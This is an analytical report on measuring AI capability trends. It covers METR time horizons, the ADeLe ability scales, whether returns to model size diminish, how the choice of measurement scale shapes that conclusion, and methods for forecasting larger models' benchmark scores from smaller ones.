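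METR has since built a harder set of tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose human times are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) isn't directly comparable with the January estimates because the tasks differ.

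The models did worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't extend to choosing which research to do.

### How small gains in accuracy become large gains in length

In its 2025 summary of the method, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show why a small improvement on each step can then matter a great deal. As in exact-match scoring, a model with a constant accuracy p per step completes n steps with probability p^n if its errors are independent and any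 one of them ruins the task. This chance is 50% when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The table gives this length and the lengths for higher success rates.

| Accuracy per step | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a 50% chance of success | 69 | 138 | 693 |
| Steps with an 80% chance of success | 22 | 45 | 223 |
| Steps with a 99% chance of success | 1 | 2 | 10 |

When step accuracy is near 100%, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, a chart of accuracy shows a gain of less than one percentage point, while a chart of task length shows a tenfold increase. Which chart is more useful depends on the work, since for someone whose tasks have ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 99%.

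Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They had models keep a running total of values looked up in a list, and supplied both the plan and the knowledge needed, so that only execution could fail. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their earlier errors. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before each answer did. The formula can therefore overstate how long a task models can complete when they answer without reasoning.

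METR's results also differ from the formula, but in the other direction. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. It is actually four to six times shorter, so success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. One reason is that tasks of similar length aren't equally hard for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third and failed in every attempt on another third. With an even chance on each attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only 1.6% of the tasks.

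Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Kwa and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Horizons can therefore grow because models correct more of their errors, even if they make just as many.

### Human time on the ADeLe scales

Zhou and colleagues' Volume scale is also based on human time, and it is logarithmic. Above the lowest levels, each level represents about ten times as much time as the one before. Level 5 begins at about 16 hours, so level 4 begins at roughly an hour and a half and level 3 at about ten minutes.

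A steady rise in Volume therefore means that task length is growing exponentially. One level equals 3.3 doublings, so a horizon that doubles every 207 days would gain about half a level a year, and one that doubles every 89 days would gain about one and a quarter. None of the other ADeLe scales has a physical unit, so a straight line on them is harder to interpret.

The ADeLe researchers have now scored 21 models. If we group the 18 scales into ten areas and plot the record score in each against release date, the records rise in nearly straight lines, except perhaps in attention, and no plateau is visible. Volume follows the same pattern, which agrees with METR's finding of exponential growth. Wherever a comparison was possible, the best models passed the level of a good 13- or 14-year-old pupil, in about the top fifth, between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

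These lines are only moderate evidence that progress is steady. A record can't fall, so a slowdown would show up only as smaller or less frequent records, which are hard to detect with 21 models. The set also lacks Claude and some other major model families. Adding them could only raise the records, which could make the slope steeper or shallower depending on when those models came out.

The records now exceed level 5 in every area, and ADeLe scores above that level are extrapolated. In Volume, only 48 of the items that pass the ADeLe filter are at level 5. A plateau above that level could therefore easily go unnoticed.

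## Whether returns to model size diminish

The highest scores on ADeLe's ability scales have kept rising with release date, but according to its developers, ability grows more slowly once models become very large. Both can be true, because newer models usually have better training data and methods as well as more parameters. Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models of different sizes that are otherwise as similar as possible.

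### The claim

Zhou and colleagues plotted each of the 18 abilities against parameter count for two families, the five Llama models and the four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They consider the most notable result to be a "clear diminishing return from the second largest to the largest model" in both families and on nearly all the scales. They conclude that gains in skill taper off beyond a certain size. The supplement to the *Nature* version also has a section on these curves.

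They compare the ability curves with accuracy curves for the same models on the 20 benchmarks, and argue that saturation can hide gains in ability.

The general point is sound, but it doesn't support the claim about size. If accuracy had been hiding gains among the largest models, the ability curves should have kept rising where the accuracy curves flattened, but they flatten too. The ability curves add evidence of a slowdown only if the accuracy curves don't already show one.

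### The same slowdown in plain accuracy

The preprint gives each model's accuracy on all 16,108 items together. The other columns in this table follow from those figures by simple arithmetic.

| Step in size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Gain in log-odds | Doublings in size | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 to 3 | 21.6% to 37.8% | 0.79 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| Llama, 3 to 11 | 37.8% to 46.3% | 0.35 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
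| Llama, 11 to 90 | 46.3% to 64.5% | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, 90 to 405 | 64.5% to 68.3% | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, 1.5 to 7 | 35.3% to 55.5% | 0.83 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, 7 to 14 | 55.5% to 69.8% | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 14 to 32 | 69.8% to 74.8% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.21 |

In both families, the gain in accuracy per doubling of model size falls to about a third of its previous value at the last step, so the slowdown is visible without an ability scale. The 100% limit can't explain it, because the largest models score only 68% and 75%, while o1 scores 84% on the same items. Some of the 20 benchmarks contain only easy questions and may well be saturated, but the collection as a whole is not.

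Faulty questions don't explain the drop either. If a tenth of the items were impossible to get right, dividing each accuracy by 0.9 would correct for them, and the last two rates would still fall from 0.29 to 0.10 for Llama and from 0.76 to 0.30 for Qwen.

Pooled accuracy has another weakness. If the items a model family still fails are much harder than those it already gets right, its score will stall even while its ability rises steadily. The ADeLe fit weights all ADeLe levels equally, so an uneven mix of levels is less likely to have caused the slowdown in the ability curves.

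The accuracies also provide a rough check on whether Llama's gains slowed because there were too few items of the right difficulty. Qwen rose from 55.5% to 69.8% in a single doubling, which covers the whole range that Llama took more than two doublings to cross. A shortage of suitable items should have slowed both families in that range, unless they were solving quite different items.

The agreement among the scales is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because all 18 curves end with the same two pairs of models and many items count towards several scales. If the largest Llama model underperforms for a reason unrelated to its size, it will underperform on most of the scales.

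The results also don't show a particular size beyond which gains taper off. Qwen's gains slowed after 14 billion parameters, but Llama gained 0.25 per doubling between 11 and 90 billion, more than in the step before.

### How much nine models can show

The pooled scores cover so many questions that luck in choosing them has little effect. The largest Llama model leads the next largest by 3.8 points, which is about seven standard errors if the questions are independent. Questions from the same task tend to be similar, so the lead is fewer standard errors than that, but it is probably real.

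The results for individual abilities are less certain. Only about 300 items measure the modelling of other minds. With that many items, the standard error of the difference between two models would be nearly 4 points if each model had answered a separate sample of items. Both models answered the same items, which reduces the error, but a gain of this size could still be hard to detect. The preprint shows no error margins on its curves of ability against size. The *Nature* supplement adds an analysis of the confidence intervals of the success curves used to calculate the abilities.

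The main problem is that each family has so few sizes, which more items wouldn't solve. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of a correct answer against the logarithm of size for the four smaller Llama models predicts a score of 78% for the largest, which scored 68%. But the four models are scattered so widely around the line that chance would produce a miss this large about a quarter of the time. For Qwen, a line through the three smaller models also predicts 78%, the actual score is 75%, and chance would produce such a miss about half the time. Both probabilities assume that deviations from the line are random and normally distributed. The largest model scored below the prediction in both families, but neither result rules out a constant gain in log-odds per doubling of size.

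### What else changed along with size

The five Llama models differ in design as well as size. The largest belongs to version 3.1 and the other four to version 3.2. According to a footnote in the preprint, the models with 11 and 90 billion parameters are multimodal, made to handle images as well as text. Zhou and colleagues tested them only on text, where any parameters devoted to images would presumably contribute little.

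Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If the text-processing parts of the two multimodal models also had about 8 and 70 billion parameters, the gains per doubling would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.07. This would smooth the uneven middle of the series but leave the slowdown at the end.

Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. Zhou and colleagues also tested two older OpenAI models, Babbage-002 with 1.3 billion parameters and Davinci-002 with 175 billion. They scored 10.2% and 15.7%, a gain of only 0.07 in log-odds per doubling of size. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 21.6%. OpenAI hadn't trained the two older models to follow instructions, and they often repeated the question instead of answering it.

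A low gain per doubling therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model family is too large to benefit from further growth. Babbage and Davinci show a low gain at the bottom of the accuracy range.

The Qwen results are harder to interpret because all four models were distilled from the same teacher, R1. A student that mainly imitates its teacher has less to gain as it approaches the teacher's level, so the slowdown after 14 billion parameters might reflect a limit set by R1. One could test this by distilling the same models from a stronger teacher and checking whether the largest model's lead grows.

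Parameter count is also only one part of the training budget. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss has separate terms for parameters and training text. Suppose each term contributes 0.20 to the loss, and doubling the parameters or the text cuts the corresponding term by a fifth. The next table shows the sum of the two terms.

| | Start | After 1 doubling | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
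| Double only the parameters | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Double the parameters and the text | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If a developer enlarges only the model, the total cannot fall below 0.20, and each doubling helps less than the one before. Enlarging both the model and its training text removes that limit, but each doubling then quadruples the training compute instead of doubling it. The preprint doesn't report how much text each model was trained on, so readers can't tell how much of the slowdown comes from size and how much from a shortage of text relative to size.

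### A straight line among smaller models

Truong and colleagues, by contrast, found a linear relationship between ability and the logarithm of training compute. It held whether they scored answers by probability or as right or wrong, and whether or not they allowed items to differ in discrimination.

Their models are better suited to the question, because they come from a controlled experiment with 14 sizes trained on each mixture of text. Truong and colleagues fitted the line using only the finished model at each size. A model saved midway through training hasn't yet gone through the planned reduction in learning rate, so its compute isn't comparable with a finished model's.

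But the largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, the size of the smallest Llama. Ability could easily rise in a straight line up to that size and bend beyond 90 billion. The axes also differ, since one measures compute and the other measures model size. If training text grows in proportion to model size, each doubling of size takes four times the compute, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute is also straight against the logarithm of size. If the text grows more slowly than the model, the two curves can have different shapes.

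Truong and colleagues also fitted the usual scaling law for loss to the same models. That law levels off at an irreducible loss, whereas the line for ability has no limit. The two fits therefore make very different predictions for much larger models, and results from models of up to 1 billion parameters can't show which is right.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that returns to model size are diminishing may mean that each added parameter brings less improvement, that each doubling of size brings less improvement, or that the improvement is worth less in practice.

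Returns per added parameter diminish sharply. Between 1 and 3 billion parameters, the Llama family gained 0.40 in log-odds per additional billion. Between 90 and 405 billion, it gained about 0.0005. But much of this decline would occur even if every doubling helped equally. If ability follows

θ = a ln N + b

where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants, one more parameter adds about a/N. Going from 200 to 400 billion parameters then brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 2 billion, at 200 times the cost in parameters. Truong and colleagues' straight line implies diminishing returns of this kind to compute.

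Zhou and colleagues' claim is more interesting if it is about doublings of model size, since developers usually plan growth in multiples. If each doubling brings a smaller gain than the last, progress will slow even when size grows exponentially. The last steps in both families fit this pattern, though there are doubts about how comparable the models are.

Moving from the 90-billion-parameter Llama to the 405-billion one reduces the failure rate from 35.5% to 31.7%, eliminating about one failure in nine, but requires running 4.5 times as many parameters for every answer. The distilled Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, fails only 25.2% of the time. If Llama continued to gain 0.08 per doubling in size, it would need about four more doublings, to roughly 7 trillion parameters, to match that score. For someone choosing between a larger model and better training, this comparison favours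 training.

For long tasks, a constant gain in log-odds per doubling of model size can become more valuable as models grow, because each doubling can add more steps to the tasks a model can complete than the last one did. Under the step-accuracy formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If each doubling adds 0.25 to the log-odds of success on a step, that number rises to 88 after one doubling, 113 after two and 146 after three.

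### Why the type of scale matters

Zhou and colleagues use Stevens's typology of measurement, which distinguishes scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be far larger than the gap between second and third. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so we can say that one thing is twice as long as another.

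Returns to model size diminish if later gains in ability are smaller than earlier ones, and comparing the sizes of gains requires at least an interval scale. If ability is only ordinal, we can rank the 11-billion, 90-billion and 405-billion models, but we can't say that the gain from 90 to 405 billion parameters is smaller than the gain from 11 to 90 billion.

Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to form a ratio scale, but they acknowledge that specialists disagree about whether test results can support one. Some think statements about the odds of success are meaningful enough to provide a unit, while others object that stretching the scale in any way that preserves order would fit the results equally well.

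The Rasch model shows why the disagreement is hard to settle with data. If we replace its ability θ and item difficulty z with ψ = exp(θ) and ζ = exp(z), the formula for the chance of success becomes

P = ψ / (ψ + ζ)

Every model has the same chance of success on every item as before, so the new scale fits any set of results as well as the old one. It is also simple to interpret, because a model with twice the ability has twice the odds of success on each item.

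The shape of the trend, however, is different. The table shows five models equally spaced in θ, with two other ways of labelling the same abilities.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability as θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ability as exp(θ) | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 |
| Ability as the square root of θ | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Chance of success on an item with z = 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

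With each doubling of model size, ability rises by a constant amount on the θ scale, a growing amount on the exponential scale and a shrinking amount on the square-root scale. The last row is the same for all three scales, so a forecaster can't use test results to decide which one is right.

The same applies to the straight line that Truong and colleagues found. If θ = a ln C + b, where C is compute, then

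exp(θ) = e^b × C^a

This curve accelerates when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Plotted against compute itself, it still flattens if a is less than 1.

### Relabelling the Llama and Qwen results

The same approach can make the slowdown in the two families disappear. Each percentage in the next table is the gain per doubling at the family's last step divided by the gain per doubling at the step before. A value below 100% means progress slowed.

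| Unit of measurement | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% | 29% |
| Log-odds | 32% | 34% |
| Odds | 49% | 52% |
| Odds cubed | 104% | 111% |

In accuracy and log-odds, progress at the last step slows to about a third of the previous rate. In odds, it slows to about half, and in cubed odds it speeds up slightly. All four rows come from the same accuracies and put the models in the same order. An analyst could stretch the ADeLe scales in a similar way, although pooled accuracy isn't an ADeLe ability.

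Measuring ability in human time can have a similar effect to measuring it in cubed odds, a unit few people would choose. Suppose a model's log-odds of success fall by one unit whenever tasks become ten times as long. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then proportional to its odds of success on a fixed task, raised to the power 2.3. With METR's typical slope, the power is about 1.2. How much progress appears to slow therefore depends partly on how quickly success falls with task length.

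### What no relabelling can change

Some conclusions hold on any scale that preserves order. Stretching the scale doesn't change which of two models has more of an ability, or the size at which two families' curves for the same ability cross. It can change crossings between different abilities, because an analyst could stretch the logic scale and leave the chemistry scale alone. A model's logic score may therefore overtake its chemistry score on one pair of scales but not on another.

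A true plateau also remains a plateau on any scale, because the gain between models of equal ability is always zero. A decline with size would likewise remain a decline. Neither family has reached a plateau in pooled accuracy, since the largest model still scores several points above the second largest.

Comparing models by size is also safe, because parameter count has a natural unit. A forecaster can ask how many times larger a model in one family must be to match a model in another. On pooled accuracy, the distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters slightly outperforms a Llama model 29 times its size, with 405 billion. Qwen still ranks higher if accuracy is converted to log-odds or cubed odds.

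The same relabelling must also apply to every model family on a given scale. Qwen crossed a range of accuracy in less than one doubling, while Llama took 2.2 doublings to cross the same range. Stretching that part of the scale would enlarge both families' gains there but couldn't make them equally fast. So Llama's last step was slow compared with Qwen's progress through the same range, whatever the unit. This comparison doesn't show whether the step was slow compared with Llama's own earlier ones.

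### Whether rubric levels can supply the unit

Zhou and colleagues treat the steps between levels as equal because the levels follow how rare success is among people. Besides their rule of thumb of one person in 10^(l−1), they give a stricter definition, in which l is the highest number for which at least 95% of samples of 10^l people would contain someone who answers correctly.

By this definition, about 26% of people would succeed on a question at the threshold for level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3 and 0.03% at level 4. These shares are about half a level lower than those from the rule of thumb, but each step up from level 2 is still a tenfold drop. The choice of definition therefore hardly affects whether progress seems to slow.

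The calibration by Romero and colleagues can't settle whether returns diminish by changing only B, the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. Reducing B from 10 to 5 multiplies every gain on a scale by about 1.4, so successive gains of 0.3 and 0.1 levels become 0.43 and 0.14, and the second gain is still a third of the first.

Uneven steps within a scale would matter more. If the share of people who succeed fell tenfold between levels 3 and 4 but a hundredfold between levels 4 and 5, a gain of 0.1 levels in the upper range would correspond to the same proportional drop in that share as a gain of 0.2 levels in the lower range. Researchers would need reliable human success rates at each level to check for this.

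Even with perfect data, rarity depends on the population. If many more people studied chemistry at university, success rates would probably rise more at some levels than at others. This would change the spacing of the chemistry scale and might change the apparent growth of models whose answers had stayed the same. One must also choose whether to measure ability by rarity or by its logarithm. An item that one person in 10,000 can solve is one level above an item that one in 1,000 can solve, but ten times as rare.

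Some independent evidence supports treating the levels of the knowledge scales as evenly spaced. Zhou and colleagues point out that time can be mapped to stages of education through the days of study each stage requires. Each stage adds a few years, so the levels are roughly evenly spaced in years of study, which is at least approximately consistent with treating a tenfold drop in success as one step. This support is weaker for logic or abstraction, which have no agreed curriculum.

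### Whether human time can supply it

Human time is a ratio scale, so it is a stronger basis for claims about returns, at least for tasks that are hard mainly because they are long. It measures specialised knowledge poorly, because someone who has never studied a subject may fail a question however long they work on it.

Even when ability is measured in time, whether returns diminish can depend on whether gains are compared in minutes or percentages. Suppose that doubling a small model's size raises its time horizon from 10 minutes to 13, and doubling a much larger model's size raises its horizon from 100 minutes to 108. The larger model gained more minutes, 8 against 3, but its horizon grew by only 8%, compared with 30% for the smaller model. Someone who pays for work by the hour may care about the minutes, while a forecaster who expects exponential growth will care about the percentage.

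A tester can check either statement. On ADeLe's logarithmic Volume scale, a smaller gain in levels per doubling of model size means each doubling multiplies task length by a smaller factor. A slowdown would be easier to interpret on this scale than on any of the other 17. Zhou and colleagues report the slowdown on nearly all 18 scales but don't name the exceptions in their preprint.

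## Forecasting larger models: tests on models held out of the fit

Whether returns to model size diminish depends partly on the unit used to measure ability. A forecast of how many items a larger model will answer correctly is easier to judge, because anyone can test the model and count. To check a forecasting method, researchers can fit the formula to weaker or earlier models, predict the scores of stronger or later models held out of the fit, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. An ability scale is useful for forecasting only if it predicts these scores better than a curve fitted to plain accuracy.

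A smooth curve fitted to small models can badly mispredict the scores of larger ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and extended it to 32 billion. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100%, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 12%.

Most of that error probably came from noise. The researchers later used 4,096 attempts per problem to estimate the two small models' success rates at 0.175% and 0.665%, and a sigmoid through those rates would predict 22%. But the forecast used only ten attempts at each of 60 problems. In those 600 attempts, the smaller model should get about one answer right. If it gets none, the data put almost no limit on how steep the curve can be.

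One held-out model is also too few to choose between methods. When Lourie and colleagues used the same exponent for the parameter and data terms in their scaling law for loss, predictions improved slightly at 268 million parameters but got worse at 67 to 134 million.

### Observational scaling laws

Developers typically release only three to five sizes of a model, too few to fit a reliable curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore pooled public models from many families. They assume that some families turn training compute into capability more efficiently than others, but that models with the same capabilities perform alike on harder tasks.

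They began with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis to reduce these scores to a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three components accounted for about 97% of the variation.

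Within each family, the components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A sigmoid then links them to the task the forecaster cares about:

S ≈ a·log C + b

ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ w·S + v

S stands for the components, C for training compute and P for the success rate on the target task. The constants a and b differ between families, while the weights w and the constant v are the same for all families. For the first component, the straight line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.

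In this invented example with a single component, family B needs only a tenth of family A's compute to reach the same capability.

| Training compute | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A: capability S | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Family A: success on the target task | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| Family B: capability S | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Family B: success on the target task | 27% | 73% | 95% |

The two families form separate curves when plotted against compute, but all six models lie on the same curve when plotted against S. Results from either family therefore help to locate that curve.

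Ruan and colleagues tested the method in three ways. They used models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how stronger models would do on tasks where abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Finally, they predicted how much reasoning step by step, or taking the most common of several answers, would help stronger models. They report accurate predictions in all three tests, and they published their fitted formulas so that they could check them against future models.

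The GPT-4 test is impressive, but its prediction started from GPT-4's own benchmark scores, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training compute. The same method can help estimate the result of an expensive agent test from cheaper benchmarks. Forecasting a model that hasn't been built requires first predicting its capabilities from compute, which adds another source of error.

The components can also saturate, because they are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The forecaster would then have to add harder benchmarks and refit the components.

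### Family effects and stated uncertainty

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that the observational method predicts poorly because it needs too many separate coefficients, although their own comparison of errors doesn't include it. They instead give each model a small number of skills:

θ = α + β₁ ln s + β₂ ln t + β₃ ln s ln t

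expected score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−(λ·θ + b)))

The first formula applies to each skill θ separately, where s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The family effect α is the same for all models in a family. In the second formula, λ is how much a benchmark depends on each skill, b is how easy the benchmark is, and γ is the score from guessing. This is close to item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. Actual scores vary around the expected score, so the researchers can give each prediction a range.

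Cai and colleagues fitted the formulas to 285 models from 170 families, using 12 benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboards. They settled on four skills, roughly mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logic. They then predicted scores for models such as Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B, using data that included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% ranges contained the real score. The ranges were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning benchmarks on which scores don't rise consistently with size. Most of the width came from the scatter of scores rather than from uncertainty about the constants, so more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the ranges much.

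The supplement compares the method's predictions with simpler ones. The errors are average absolute differences from the real scores, in percentage points.

| Method | Error on held-out models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy curve in compute, ignoring family | 14.2 |
| Accuracy curve in parameters and tokens, ignoring family | 11.0 |
| Accuracy curve in compute, with a separate level for each family | 4.8 |
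| Accuracy curve in parameters and tokens, with a separate level for each family | 6.1 |
| Best version of Sloth, an earlier method based on skills | 5.9 |
| Cai and colleagues' method with four skills | 7.1 |

The plain accuracy curve with a separate level for each model family had the smallest error, and it beat the four-skill method on every benchmark except MATH. Cai and colleagues describe their four-skill method as slightly worse and defend it as easier to interpret, but its error is about 50% larger. Most of the improvement over the simplest curve came from knowing a model's family, which doesn't require an ability scale.

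It isn't clear how much data from the test models' families was used in the fit. According to the supplement, the researchers excluded those families, but estimating a separate level for a family requires data from at least one of its members.

A law that predicts scores well may still be a poor guide to training. Under the four-skill law, the best model for mathematics on a budget of 6.4 × 10²² operations has 0.7 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, while the best for common sense has 71 billion parameters and is trained on 0.15 trillion tokens. Both token counts are at the limits that Cai and colleagues set to stay within their data. Developers often train every size in a family on the same amount of text, so the estimated effect of tokens comes largely from comparing families. Families trained on more text may also have better data and methods, and the estimate could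 wrongly include the benefits of those.

### Giving weak models part of the solution

None of these methods helps much if all the small models score near zero on the target benchmark. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the researchers make the problems easier by revealing part of a worked solution, so that even weak models get some right. They then fit one formula to scores at every level of help:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

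C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or parameter count, and H is the amount of help, with H = 0 for the original benchmark. F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid. To forecast a larger model's score, one uses that model's value of C and sets H to zero.

In the next example, F and B are 0, A is 1, and the sum inside the exponential is 2(C − 23.5) + 8H.

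| Training compute | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help (H = 0) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| Half the solution (H = 0.5) | 4.7% | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Giving a model half the solution raises its accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. With help, the two smallest models show a clear trend that would be almost invisible without it. But the forecaster now has to extrapolate both to more compute and to less help, and has to assume that the same amount of help remains equivalent to the same multiple of compute.

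The researchers helped the models in three ways. They showed the model the first part of a solution, showed it the whole solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They tested the first two methods on four families of finished models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, using AIME and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard collection of 2,500 questions. They tested all three on Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, using GSM8K.

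The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. The formula, fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations and using hints from a stronger model, predicted that score to within 3 points. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

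A two-step forecast, which predicted loss on the worked solutions and then accuracy from that loss, also failed, with errors of 16 to 24 points, because the curve relating loss to accuracy again had to be fitted to accuracies near zero. The researchers then used an idea from observational scaling laws and added 11 outside models to the fit of that curve, some stronger than the target. This fixed the curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in accuracy. Anyone training a model beyond the current frontier would also have no stronger models to add to the fit.

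Making a benchmark easier doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. If the tester gives the correct answer with probability H, every model that scores zero unaided will score H, however close it was to solving the problems. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, forecasts based on this kind of help were useless. Giving models part of a worked solution is different because a slightly stronger model can make better use of it.

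The choice of model families favours hints. The main results cover only families in which some models scored zero on the original benchmark and others didn't, where accuracy alone provides the least information for fitting a curve. Forecasts using hints were more accurate in 17 of those 19 cases. Hints would probably improve a fit much less if the models already scored between 20 and 60%.

The forecasts also depend on how the solution is shown to the models and how many training runs are averaged. For Delphi, masked solutions gave forecasts that were too low and partial solutions gave forecasts that were too high, so averaging the two cancelled much of the error. Even when given the entire solution, Delphi models below 10²² operations scored at most 12%. With the stronger model's help, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs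 per size, but 10.2 points with one run per size.

Writing hints requires a correct solution to every problem. Frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions for AIME and HLE, and the researchers kept only the HLE questions for which they could generate a correct one. The researchers have therefore forecast when weaker models will solve problems that stronger models can already solve. Forecasting when any model will first solve a problem would require solutions written by people.

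### When the training method changes

All these tests are easier when the held-out model was trained much like the others. Van Adrichem and colleagues also measured AIME accuracy for two generations of Qwen, and the results show how much a new training method can affect accuracy.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.5–0.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 3–4 | 7–8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 7.7% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
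| Qwen3 | 12.9% | 37.3% | 64.5% | 68.1% | 72.2% | 75.1% |

The smallest Qwen3 model nearly matches the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 53 times as many parameters. A law that fitted Qwen2.5 perfectly would still have predicted 13% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is 62 points too low. Alibaba trained Qwen3 to reason at length before answering and distilled its smaller models from larger ones. It also changed the training text, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

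A hinted law in parameters has no term for any of this, and a law in pre-training compute wouldn't have one either. Both leave out the compute spent on reasoning training, the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, and the compute a model uses to answer, for example in repeated attempts at the same problem.

Adding terms to the formula works only if the fitted models differ in what those terms measure. If none of them had reasoning training, the fit can't estimate its effect. Weak models can sometimes provide the needed data. Ruan and colleagues, for example, predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would help stronger models from how much it helped weaker ones. But this requires weak models that can already use the technique.

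Cai and colleagues' family effect can account for a new training method once some models trained with it have scores, so they treat the base and fine-tuned versions of a model as separate families. Before any scores exist, a forecaster knows only how much families usually differ. In their fit, the family effects for each skill have a standard deviation of 1. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, having ten times as many parameters adds about 1 to mathematical skill. A family one standard deviation above average is therefore about as good at mathematics as an average family whose models are ten times as large.

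A single small model from the new family can reduce this uncertainty considerably. Suppose a forecaster knows the score of the smallest Qwen3 model and assumes that log-odds rise with size as they did for Qwen2.5. The forecast for the largest Qwen3 model is then just over 90%, about 16 points too high instead of 62 too low. It is still too high because Qwen3 gained less from size than Qwen2.5 did. Cai and colleagues suggest letting the effect of size differ between families, but estimating it would require at least two models from each family.

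Observational scaling laws work best for a new method if the new model's benchmark scores are available, because the formula that predicts target-task performance from capability doesn't include compute. But it assumes that the relationship between the benchmarks and the task stays the same. If reasoning training raises mathematics scores much more than it improves agent performance, the formula will predict too high an agent score.

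### How to compare the four measures fairly

A fair test would compare forecasts for the same held-out models on the same items, made using accuracy, loss, an ability scale estimated from many models' results, and an ability scale based on item demands. Errors in units of ability or loss can't be compared directly, so each method must produce a predicted chance of success on every item. The average of those chances is the predicted accuracy.

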